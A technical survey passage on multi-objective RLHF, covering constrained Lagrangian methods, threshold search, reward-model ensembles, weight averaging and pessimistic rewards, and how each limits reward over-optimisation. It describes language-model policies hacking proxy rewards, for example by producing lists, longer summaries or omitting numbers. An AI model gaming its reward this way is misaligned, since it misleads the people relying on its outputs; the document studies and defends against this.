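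A weighted sum can reach any policy that the constrained method can, except when a multiplier is negative. This is because, for fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian is a KL-penalised weighted sum with $\beta = 1$ and weights $\mu_i$. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that their method did well because it adjusts the weights during training, and note that fixing the multipliers at their ideal values may not lead to the right policy. That can happen when several policies tie for the optimum. But if the policy can be any stochastic policy, the KL term leaves only one optimum, so the right fixed weights would be enough. The method's likely benefits are that it finds suitable weights automatically and gives the policy no reason to keep raising a reward that has reached its threshold.

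A longer run supports the second of these benefits. The team trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, using settings tuned for the original 128,000 steps. ξ-PPO's evaluation score was more stable than PPO's, though the comparison used only three random seeds.

Lowering the thresholds by 10% made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off at a lower value. Raising them by 10% also gave worse results, because the policy kept optimising rewards that had stopped being useful and gave little weight to the KL term. The joint proxy points worked better than the separate ones, as the example of linked rewards suggests.

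### Searching for thresholds during one run

Ten trial runs followed by a final run take about 1.4 million training steps. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced this to a single run of 256,000 steps by changing the thresholds during training with a search method called Nelder–Mead. With two rewards, the search keeps three pairs of thresholds. At each stage it takes the pair with the lowest evaluation score and tries a new pair on the opposite side of the other two. ξ-PPO then trains the policy towards the new thresholds, and whether the search keeps them depends on the evaluation score. If the policy hasn't reached them within an eighth of the run, the search scores the policy as it is.

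The single run produced a strong evaluation score with a fraction of the total computation. In one example, the search settled on a local peak of the fitted surface, while other runs found the highest peak. The team warn that few pairs of thresholds were achievable in this task, so the search may have started near a good pair by chance. They had to start it close to the untrained model's scores because it otherwise proposed pairs that no policy could reach.

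The search also assumes that the thresholds determine the evaluation score. When it tries a pair of thresholds within 5% of an earlier pair, it reuses the earlier score without retraining. But two policies with the same proxy rewards may differ in quality, and Wolf and colleagues found that policies often fail to recover after over-optimisation. A search that tries a harmful threshold early could therefore damage every later policy in the run.

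### What the constraint method guarantees

The constraint method, a standard technique of this kind in multi-objective optimisation, maximises one objective and sets a minimum for each of the others. It can find every Pareto-optimal policy, even one where the Pareto front curves inward. When each minimum equals a Pareto-optimal policy's own score on that objective, no other policy can meet all the minimums and score higher on the remaining objective, because it would then dominate the Pareto-optimal one. Conversely, any solution of the constrained problem is at least weakly Pareto-optimal, because a policy that was better on every objective would also meet the minimums and score higher on the objective being maximised.

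These proofs need neither convexity nor positive weights, but they do need an exact solution of the constrained problem. A Lagrangian may not find one. In the earlier example with responses A (1, 0), B (0, 1) and C (0.4, 0.4), C is the best deterministic policy when average harmlessness must be at least 0.3. The Lagrangian values are

$$\text{A: } 1 - 0.3\mu, \qquad \text{B: } 0.7\mu, \qquad \text{C: } 0.4 + 0.1\mu.$$

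C scores higher than A only if $\mu$ exceeds 1.5, and higher than B only if $\mu$ is below 0.67, so no multiplier makes C the best option. The Lagrangian shares this limitation with the weighted sum it contains.

Allowing random policies closes the gap, as it did for weighted sums, but the result then depends on when training stops. Suppose training always moves to the best response for the current multiplier. When $\mu$ is below 1, the best response is A, which violates the constraint by 0.3 and so raises the multiplier. When $\mu$ is above 1, the best response is B, which exceeds the minimum by 0.7 and so lowers the multiplier. With small steps, training spends 70% of its time on A and 30% on B. The average of these policies is the correct solution, the mixture worth (0.7, 0.3), but the final policy either always gives the dangerous answer or always refuses.

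### The policy that developers actually release

Developers usually release the last version of a model, but the classical guarantee is about averages over training. It says that the averages of the policies and multipliers converge to a saddle point, where changing the policy alone can't raise the Lagrangian and changing the multipliers alone can't lower it. The guarantee assumes that the problem is convex in the multipliers and concave in a suitable description of the policy. Averaging the parameters of the saved networks doesn't average their behaviour in this sense. To use the average policy, a developer would have to keep the old versions and choose one at random for each request.

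Convergence can also be slow. Moskovitz and colleagues cite a bound on the average constraint violation, for a broad class of policies, that shrinks in proportion to $K^{-1/4}$, where $K$ is the number of updates. Making that bound ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many updates.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, address the last version directly. They explain the problem with a game in which one player changes $x$ to raise $xy$ while the other changes $y$ to lower it. The saddle point is $x = y = 0$, and the usual simultaneous updates are

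$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \alpha x_t.$$

Squaring and adding gives $x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \alpha^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$, so the players spiral outwards. With $\alpha = 0.1$, after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far from the saddle point as they started.

Optimistic updates counter the spiral by using a prediction of the next gradient. The simplest version replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, which is what the next gradient would be if it changed by the same amount again. In the same game, this shrinks the distance to about 0.6% of its starting value after 1,000 steps.

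For policies that can take any form, Li, Ju and Shroff prove that their optimistic method brings the last policy and multipliers to the saddle point at a geometric rate. The theorem has three main premises:

- Some policy meets every constraint with room to spare.
- All rewards are bounded.
- The starting policy gives every response at least some fixed probability $p_{\min} > 0$.

For neural networks, they prove only that the last policy comes within some distance of the solution. That distance depends on the error in each update and on $p_{\min}$, which is tiny for whole responses. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability below $10^{-30}$. The guarantee may therefore be too loose to tell us much about a real language model.

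Li, Ju and Shroff experimented with a 7-billion-parameter model and the reward models from Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University published in 2023. Safe RLHF maximises a learned helpfulness reward while keeping the average output of a learned cost model, which rates harm, below a limit. It alternates a few training steps on the policy with an update of the multiplier. Li, Ju and Shroff deliberately made this standard procedure unstable by using large step sizes. With those step sizes, the optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored better than the standard procedure on both helpfulness and safety.

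The result shows that optimism can help when training is unstable, but not that it helps at ordinary step sizes. The experiment used PPO for the policy and applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier, so it didn't test the full method in the theorem. The scores came from the same reward and cost models that guided training, so they don't show whether the policy was actually safer.

Stable multipliers don't prevent every failure, as the collapse of the Lagrangian run in *Multi-Reward Hacking* showed.

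### From a proxy threshold to a true one

If people require an average true reward of at least $\theta$, the developer has to require an average proxy reward of at least $\theta + e$, where $e$ bounds the difference between the trained policy's average proxy reward and its average true reward. The bound must hold for the trained policy, not just the starting policy. For the earlier reward model that overrates one response in 1,000, a margin of 0.01 would cover the starting policy but not best-of-1,000 sampling, which needs a margin of 6.3.

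A KL budget can provide a valid margin if the developer knows how the errors are distributed. Suppose that under the starting policy the error is normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. The inequality that limited the gain in true reward to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ limits the average error in the same way:

$$e \le \tau\sqrt{2K}.$$

The error of the helpfulness model that favours long answers has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the margin at a KL divergence of 2 is 1. Training on that reward alone reaches a proxy reward of 2.24, which guarantees a true reward of at least 1.24, and the actual value is 1.79. The guarantee weakens as the error grows, and when the error varies as much as the proxy, there is no guarantee of any gain. Kwa and colleagues' result rules out any margin of this kind when errors are heavy-tailed.

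Raising a threshold past the proxy point can also lower the true reward. In the earlier example of three responses with proxy rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the true reward peaks when the average proxy reward is about 0.94. A cautious developer who raised the required proxy reward to 0.99 would lower the true reward from 0.69 to 0.55. If the peak true reward is below what people require, no threshold on this proxy is enough.

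The zero of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary, so a threshold found by experiment applies only to the reward model and mix of prompts used in that experiment. Safe RLHF gives its cost model a meaningful zero by also training it on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, so that positive costs indicate unsafe responses.

Even then, the constraint applies to the average cost. If 10% of responses have a cost of 5 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though one response in ten is clearly harmful.

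All these methods need some information about true rewards. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their approach and suggest that a well-funded developer could occasionally pause training to consult human evaluators. The answers from each round would apply only to the policies the evaluators had judged.

### Holding the proxy still on a larger model

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the constrained method on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used a single reward, with proxy reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and a gold reward model of 8 billion. The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to show when over-optimisation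 begins. They also report unstable training, which they attribute to the Lagrangian.

This is the most direct evidence against proxy points, because the method worked as designed and still did not determine the true reward. An exact optimiser would settle on the one policy that meets the threshold with the least KL divergence, but real training can keep moving among policies that have the same proxy reward and different true rewards. However, the test comes from a team with a competing method, and it did not cover training on several rewards at once.

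Their own method, BSPO, restricts the kind of text the policy writes rather than the score it reaches. The reward model also learns to predict the next token in its training data. When the policy chooses a token with almost no predicted probability, BSPO assigns the result a very low value, on the assumption that the reward model is unreliable on such text. In comparisons with responses from the starting model, the proxy agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time when the new response contained no such tokens, and 58.1% when it contained some.

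BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three sizes of proxy, and its gold reward rose throughout training. In theory, it converges to the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that stay within the familiar text. This guarantee covers only proxy reward, and even within the familiar text the proxy differed from the gold model on about a quarter of comparisons. Dai and colleagues leave extending the method to several rewards for future work.

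A developer can also limit how long a reward is active. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that lasted 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek said that using them for longer risked reward hacking. A step limit requires no threshold or multiplier, but the right number of steps depends on the model and the other rewards, so developers need outside evaluation to find it again when either changes.

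### Minimums that allow for limited data

Even without model error, a developer has to estimate from a sample of responses whether a policy meets a constraint. An intent score of 0.48 measured on 1,000 responses has a standard error of about 0.016, which is a third of the 10% change in threshold that made a visible difference in the dialogue experiment.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain et al., 2026) builds a safety margin for this into its method, MOPO, which learns directly from recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model. For each objective, MOPO estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to those of a fixed comparison policy. It then maximises this probability for a primary objective, minus a KL penalty, while requiring a minimum probability for each of the others.

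Agnihotri and colleagues point out that errors in the estimates matter more for the constraints than for the primary objective, because a constraint depends on the estimates' actual values, while the objective only needs them to rank responses correctly. MOPO therefore applies each minimum to a pessimistic estimate, which is the lowest result from any reweighting of the data within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the original. Suppose the policy has not yet changed and wins 80% of recorded comparisons on harmlessness. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the pessimistic estimate is about 72%, so a minimum of 75% would count as violated.

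The margin covers only errors that such a reweighting can reproduce. If every annotator makes the same mistake, all the reweighted versions contain it. The practical version of the published formula also omits a minus sign that appears in the theoretical one, which would turn the lower bound into an upper bound of about 88% in the example. If the experiments used the formula as printed, their constraints were looser than intended.

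MOPO also avoids choosing minimums in advance. At regular intervals, it sets each one to a fraction of what a recent version of the policy achieved. This keeps the constraints achievable but allows rewards to decline slowly. If the fraction is 0.9 and the policy only just meets each new minimum for a reward, that reward falls to 48% of its original value after seven updates. A developer with a firm safety requirement would need to keep that minimum fixed. MOPO replaces the reference policy at the same intervals, so the KL penalty doesn't limit the total distance from the original model either.

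The experiments used language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows Zephyr-7B-beta's average scores on three objectives, measured with three public reward models. PARM is a competing method that uses one reward model for all combinations of preferences.

| Training | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
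| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO dominates MODPO on these measures, but neither MOPO nor PARM dominates the other. Since the scores are proxy rewards, they can't show whether real people would judge that the minimums were met.

In a separate test, Agnihotri and colleagues set lower and upper limits on response length, which a program can measure exactly. The average length fell within these limits in every case, though individual responses could still fall outside them.

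## Combining several models of the same preference

A developer can train several reward models, together called an ensemble, on the same preference and treat disagreement among the ensemble's members as a warning that a score may be wrong.

### Disagreement as error or as trade-off

Two reward models might give the same response scores of 2 and −3. If both estimate helpfulness, at least one is wrong, and a cautious developer may distrust the higher score. If one measures helpfulness and the other harmlessness, both can be right, because a response can be helpful and harmful. What to do about it then depends on how much weight people want to give each quality.

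Taking the minimum score across an ensemble of reward models for the same objective guards against errors in individual models. When the scores come from different objectives, taking the minimum expresses a preference for balance between them, as Chebyshev scalarisation does. Developers would still have to decide whether they wanted that balance even if every reward model were perfect.

Annotators can also disagree about a single objective. If they split evenly between two responses, well-trained models in the ensemble all learn a reward difference near zero, so the ensemble shows no disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore separates uncertainty in the reward model from uncertainty in the preferences, and discounts the reward for both. Discounting for uncertainty in the preferences is a value judgement, because more labels would not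 settle which group is right.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ that the members give a response:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j R_j, \qquad \min_j R_j, \qquad \bar R - \lambda\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_j (R_j - \bar R)^2.$$

The second is worst-case optimisation, and the third subtracts a multiple of the variance among members. The table applies them to three made-up responses.

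| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Y | 0.8 from all five | 0.8 | **0.8** | **0.8** |
| Z | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | **2.0** | 0.0 | −6.0 |

The mean selects Z because of one extreme score, while the other two rules select Y. Cautious rules wrongly reject X if it is a good response that one member scores too low.

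Taking the minimum score across an ensemble makes sense only if its members share a zero point, which is arbitrary in a Bradley–Terry fit. If one member's scores for a prompt are all 10 points higher than the others', that member never supplies the minimum for that prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve this by adding a term to reward model training that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each preference pair towards zero.

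The effect of the variance penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a response with a mean reward of 2 and a variance of 1 scores 1.5 and beats one that every ensemble member scores at 1.2. If more consistent labels double all the rewards, the mean becomes 4 and the variance 4, so the first response scores 2 and loses to the second, which now scores 2.4.

### One formula for the three rules

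Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. They treat a response's reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$ that the members' scores approximate. An imagined adversary may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence. The resulting reward is

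$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The second equality follows from the inequality that gave the ceiling on true reward for a KL budget, applied to $-r/\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, the adversary can change less, and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\tilde r = \mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

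The variance penalty can be inaccurate when the scores are far from normal. For response Z at $\beta = 1$, the exact formula gives 0.22, but the variance penalty gives −6, which is below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because five members are too few to estimate the finer shape of a distribution. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members.

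The paper reports no experiments, and its formula doesn't determine how cautious to be. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the adversary as for the KL penalty on the policy, but acknowledge that the two can differ. They also show that a Bayesian derivation from the same distribution $p$ gives $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which raises the score of an uncertain response. Pessimism is therefore an extra assumption about what the developer wants to avoid.

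### Ensembles against a gold model

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, which labelled pairs of responses to about 46,000 instructions. They flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the data to imitate disagreement among annotators. Their main ensembles had five members of 44 million parameters each. The members trained on the same data, but each had a different random seed, which changed its initial output layer and the order of its examples.

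The best-of-$n$ experiments used values of $n$ up to 12,500. Ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model's with exact labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation with either type of label, but the mean did with noisy labels.

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, taking the minimum of the reward models' scores or penalising their variance reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to either method prevented over-optimisation without notably lowering the final gold score. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered that score considerably. When the policy trained on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance among the models' scores grew to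 about 2.5 times its starting value, evidently because the policy had moved towards responses on which the models disagreed. With the variance penalty, the variance rose by about 20%.

The gains held for proxies from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and four or five ensemble members were enough. But the experiment can't detect a bias that the members share with the gold model, because the gold model also scores that bias as quality.

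### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference labels. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each model five times. This let them compare pretrain ensembles, whose members come from different pretraining runs, with finetune ensembles, whose members all come from the same run.

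The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the original distribution, but their scores diverged on the responses that optimisation selected. When a reward model with 3 billion parameters was used to pick the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose by 2.21. The average score rose by 1.96 under reward models from the same pretraining run and by 1.68 under those from other runs.

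The table shows how often the selected summary beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model trained on the same preference data.

| Reward used for best-of-64 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Single reward model | 85.3% | – |

Using reward models with different pretraining helped more than combining their scores with a cautious rule. Reinforcement learning, which moves the policy further from its starting point, still produced over-optimisation. On a dialogue task with the smallest reward models, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the evaluator's score from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single model and from 1.75 to 1.22 for an ensemble of separately pretrained models.

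Ensembles did not prevent some failures that all their members rewarded. About 8% of the responses in the dialogue data were lists, compared with about 50% of the model's responses after training on an ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Summaries from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

A short calculation shows why disagreement doesn't reveal such errors. Suppose each member's error has variance 1 and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the mean of $k$ members then has variance

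$$\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{k},$$

while the expected variance among the members, calculated with $k - 1$ in the denominator, is $1 - \rho$. With five members and independent errors, the mean has an error variance of 0.2 and the members' scores have a variance of 1. With $\rho = 0.9$, the error variance is 0.92 and the disagreement only 0.1. The ensemble looks most certain when averaging has helped least.

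If every model in the ensemble favours long answers, as the helpfulness model did in the earlier example, taking the mean or minimum of their scores or penalising the variance does not remove the bias, and the same policies are still dominated in true rewards.

### Averaging the parameters of reward models

An ensemble of five reward models evaluates every response five times. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less computation, in which the members share one network and differ only in their output layers or in small sets of added parameters.

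In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) average the parameters of several reward models into one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single model. The reward models all estimate the same preference, and averaging them is meant to reduce error. *Rewarded soups*, which has the same lead author, averages policies to trade off different rewards. Ramé and colleagues suspect that error reduction also helps explain why these averaged policies sometimes beat separately trained ones.

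Ramé and colleagues use a simplified two-layer network to explain how averaging parameters differs from averaging scores. Suppose each training run has probability $p$ of learning to use some feature of the text. In the average score of many networks, the feature has a weight proportional to $p$. In the averaged network, the weight is proportional to $p^2$, because averaging shrinks the feature in both layers. If 90% of runs learn one feature and 20% learn another of equal strength, the first has 4.5 times the weight of the second when scores are averaged, and about 20 times when parameters are averaged.

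Averaging the weights of several reward models should filter out quirks of individual runs, such as memorised mistakes. In a test with a quarter of the training labels swapped, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an average of the models' scores did, and it was more accurate on summaries from new policies. But a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight, so if every run learned to prefer lists, the averaged model would prefer them too.

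Averaging the networks' weights also works only if the networks share their pretraining, and shared pretraining made the finetune ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues less diverse. Ramé and colleagues add variety by using different learning rates, data orders and starting checkpoints.

On summaries of Reddit posts, a policy trained with WARM beat a policy trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. The judge was the language model that had labelled the training data, so the comparison is a poor test for errors in those labels. When a separate, larger reward model scored the policies, quality under WARM also rose and then collapsed, but later than with a single reward model. Averaging the weights of ten models instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise the peak. WARM also did better than averaging the models' scores, though the score average used only two models.

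### Pessimism without an ensemble

More recent methods lower the scores of doubtful responses with a single reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune an ordinary reward model with a method called PET, which minimises

$$V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + c\, \mathcal{L}(r).$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ is a policy's average score under the reward model $r$, and $\pi_r$ is the best-of-$n$ policy that selects by $r$. The first two terms lower the scores of the responses that $r$ ranks highest, relative to those of a reference policy's responses. The last term is the usual loss on recorded preferences, multiplied by a coefficient $c$, and it keeps $r$ consistent with the data.

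The team then trained policies with one billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A language model compared their summaries with ones written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against people | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

PET prevented the collapse that otherwise followed when the team dropped the KL penalty, even though the policy moved far from its starting point. PET's best result was only 0.6 points above that of an ordinary reward model with the penalty, so on this task it replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it.

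Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the policy that selects by the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as any best-of-$n$ policy that the data cover. The proof assumes that the true reward is one of the functions the reward model can represent. For rewards between $-R$ and $R$, the bound contains the factor $(1 + e^R)^2$, which is about 22,000 when $R = 5$.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead detect unusual responses by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The second network's prediction error tends to be larger on unfamiliar text, so they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each method picks one of 512 responses from a 3-billion-parameter model.

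| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the second network was trained only on responses to such problems. Checking answers for correctness makes this a test against the true reward. The penalty clearly limits the damage, but the last row suggests that most of the benefit comes from choosing typical responses. On the two unfamiliar sets of problems, adding the reward model made the selection worse. Typical answers are often correct on such problems, but where the best response is unusual, the penalty could lower its score.

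*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a related penalty from the distance between a response's features and those of the starting model's responses. Distance measures can flag unfamiliar text on which all members of an ensemble would make the same mistake, but they can't detect a bias that already affects familiar text.

### A guarantee for several objectives

If pessimistic scores really are lower bounds on the true rewards, they give a guarantee for weighted sums. Let $L_i(\pi)$ be a lower bound on the true reward $J_i(\pi)$, and call the gap $U_i(\pi) = J_i(\pi) - L_i(\pi)$ the policy's uncertainty on objective $i$. Suppose the bounds hold for every objective and every policy the developer considers, and no weight is negative. If $\hat\pi$ maximises $\sum_i w_i L_i(\pi)$, then for any rival $\pi$

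$$\sum_i w_i J_i(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i L_i(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i L_i(\pi) \;=\; \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi) - \sum_i w_i U_i(\pi).$$

The first step uses the lower bounds for $\hat\pi$, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ is the maximiser. The chosen policy's true weighted value is therefore at least the rival's true weighted value minus the rival's weighted uncertainty. Valid bounds can be very loose for poor policies without weakening the comparison with a good policy. A rival may still dominate $\hat\pi$, but its weighted advantage is at most its own weighted uncertainty.

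The earlier guarantee for noisy scores is a special case. If every measured value is within $C_i$ of the true one, subtracting $C_i$ from the measured value gives a valid lower bound with an uncertainty of at most $2C_i$.

The guarantee allows $\hat\pi$ to be worse than the starting policy by up to the starting policy's uncertainty. A developer can rule this out by putting a lower bound on each policy's improvement over the starting policy. The starting policy's improvement over itself is exactly zero, with no uncertainty, so the trained policy's weighted true reward can't be lower than the starting policy's. PET's subtraction of a reference score has the same form. One objective can still fall if another gains enough, unless the developer also requires the lower bound on improvement to be at least zero for every objective.

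The premise that the bounds hold for every policy is hard to satisfy, because training searches for policies with high bounds and so tends to find those whose bounds are wrong. Suppose each of five reward models in an ensemble independently overrates a bad response with probability 0.2. The minimum of their scores overrates it with probability $0.2^5$, or about one in 3,000. A search through 10,000 bad responses then has a 96% chance of finding at least one that all five models overrate. If the models always make the same mistakes, the minimum overrates one bad response in five.

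One faulty objective is enough to break the first step of the proof. If every helpfulness model overrates long lists, the maximiser can choose a policy whose helpfulness is below its supposed lower bound, even if all the harmlessness bounds are valid. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that reward hacking is partly a problem of using a misspecified model, so more data may not help. Subtracting an uncertainty score doesn't guarantee a lower bound either. Yu and colleagues' prediction error is not measured in units of reward, and the multiple of it that worked best on one task may not cover the reward model's error on another.

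### Minimum first or sum first

A developer with several objectives and several members also has to decide whether to combine the objectives or the members first. Suppose two members score the same response, and both objectives have a weight of 1.

| | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Taking the minimum for each objective and then adding gives $1 + 1 = 2$. Adding each member's scores and then taking the minimum gives 4. The first result never exceeds the second, because every member's score on an objective is at least the minimum for that objective.

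The order in which the minimum and the sum are taken can change which response training favours. Suppose both members score another response 1.5 on each objective, so that its total is 3 under either rule. This response beats the first one if the minimum is taken first, but loses to it if the sum is taken first.

Taking the minimum on each objective before summing gives a valid lower bound on the true sum if, on each objective, at least one member doesn't overrate the response, even if it is a different member each time. The true rewards could then be 1 and 1, with member 2 right about objective 1 and member 1 right about objective 2. The sum-first rule would overstate the true sum of 2 by 2.

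Summing each member's scores before taking the minimum across members is valid if at least one member doesn't overrate the total. This is plausible when one network produces both of a member's scores and its errors on the two objectives offset each other. For example, annotators' overall verdicts may establish that the two rewards add up to 4, but not how the 4 is divided between them. Taking the minimum for each objective first would then penalise a response whose total value is well established.

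If the developer trained the helpfulness and harmlessness models separately, member 1 of one ensemble has no connection to member 1 of the other. Swapping the two members' scores on objective 2 gives sums of 6 and 2, so the sum-first result drops from 4 to 2 only because the members were renumbered. The minimum-first result stays at 2.

The variance penalty also gives different results depending on whether it is applied to each objective or to their sum. With $\lambda = 0.5$, penalising each objective separately gives 1.5 for each and a total of 3. Penalising the variance of the sums gives 4, because the members agree on the total. Only the mean gives the same result whether the members are combined before or after the objectives are summed.
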